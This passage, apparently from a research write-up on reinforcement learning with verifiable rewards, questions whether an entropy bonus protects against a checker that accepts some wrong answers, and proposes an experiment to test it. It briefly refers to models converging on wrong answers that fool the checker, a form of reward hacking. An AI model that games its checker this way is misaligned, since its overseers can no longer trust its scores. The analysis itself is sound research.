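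Those benchmarks change the questions but keep the same reward. All four groups trained against known correct answers, so their rewards probably contained few of the errors that the robustness theorems address. To test whether an entropy bonus protects against such errors, researchers would need to train models with and without a bonus, using a checker that accepts some wrong answers, and then score them with an accurate checker. A bonus might delay convergence on wrong answers that fool the checker but, as in the earlier exploit example, it would not favour correct answers over them.
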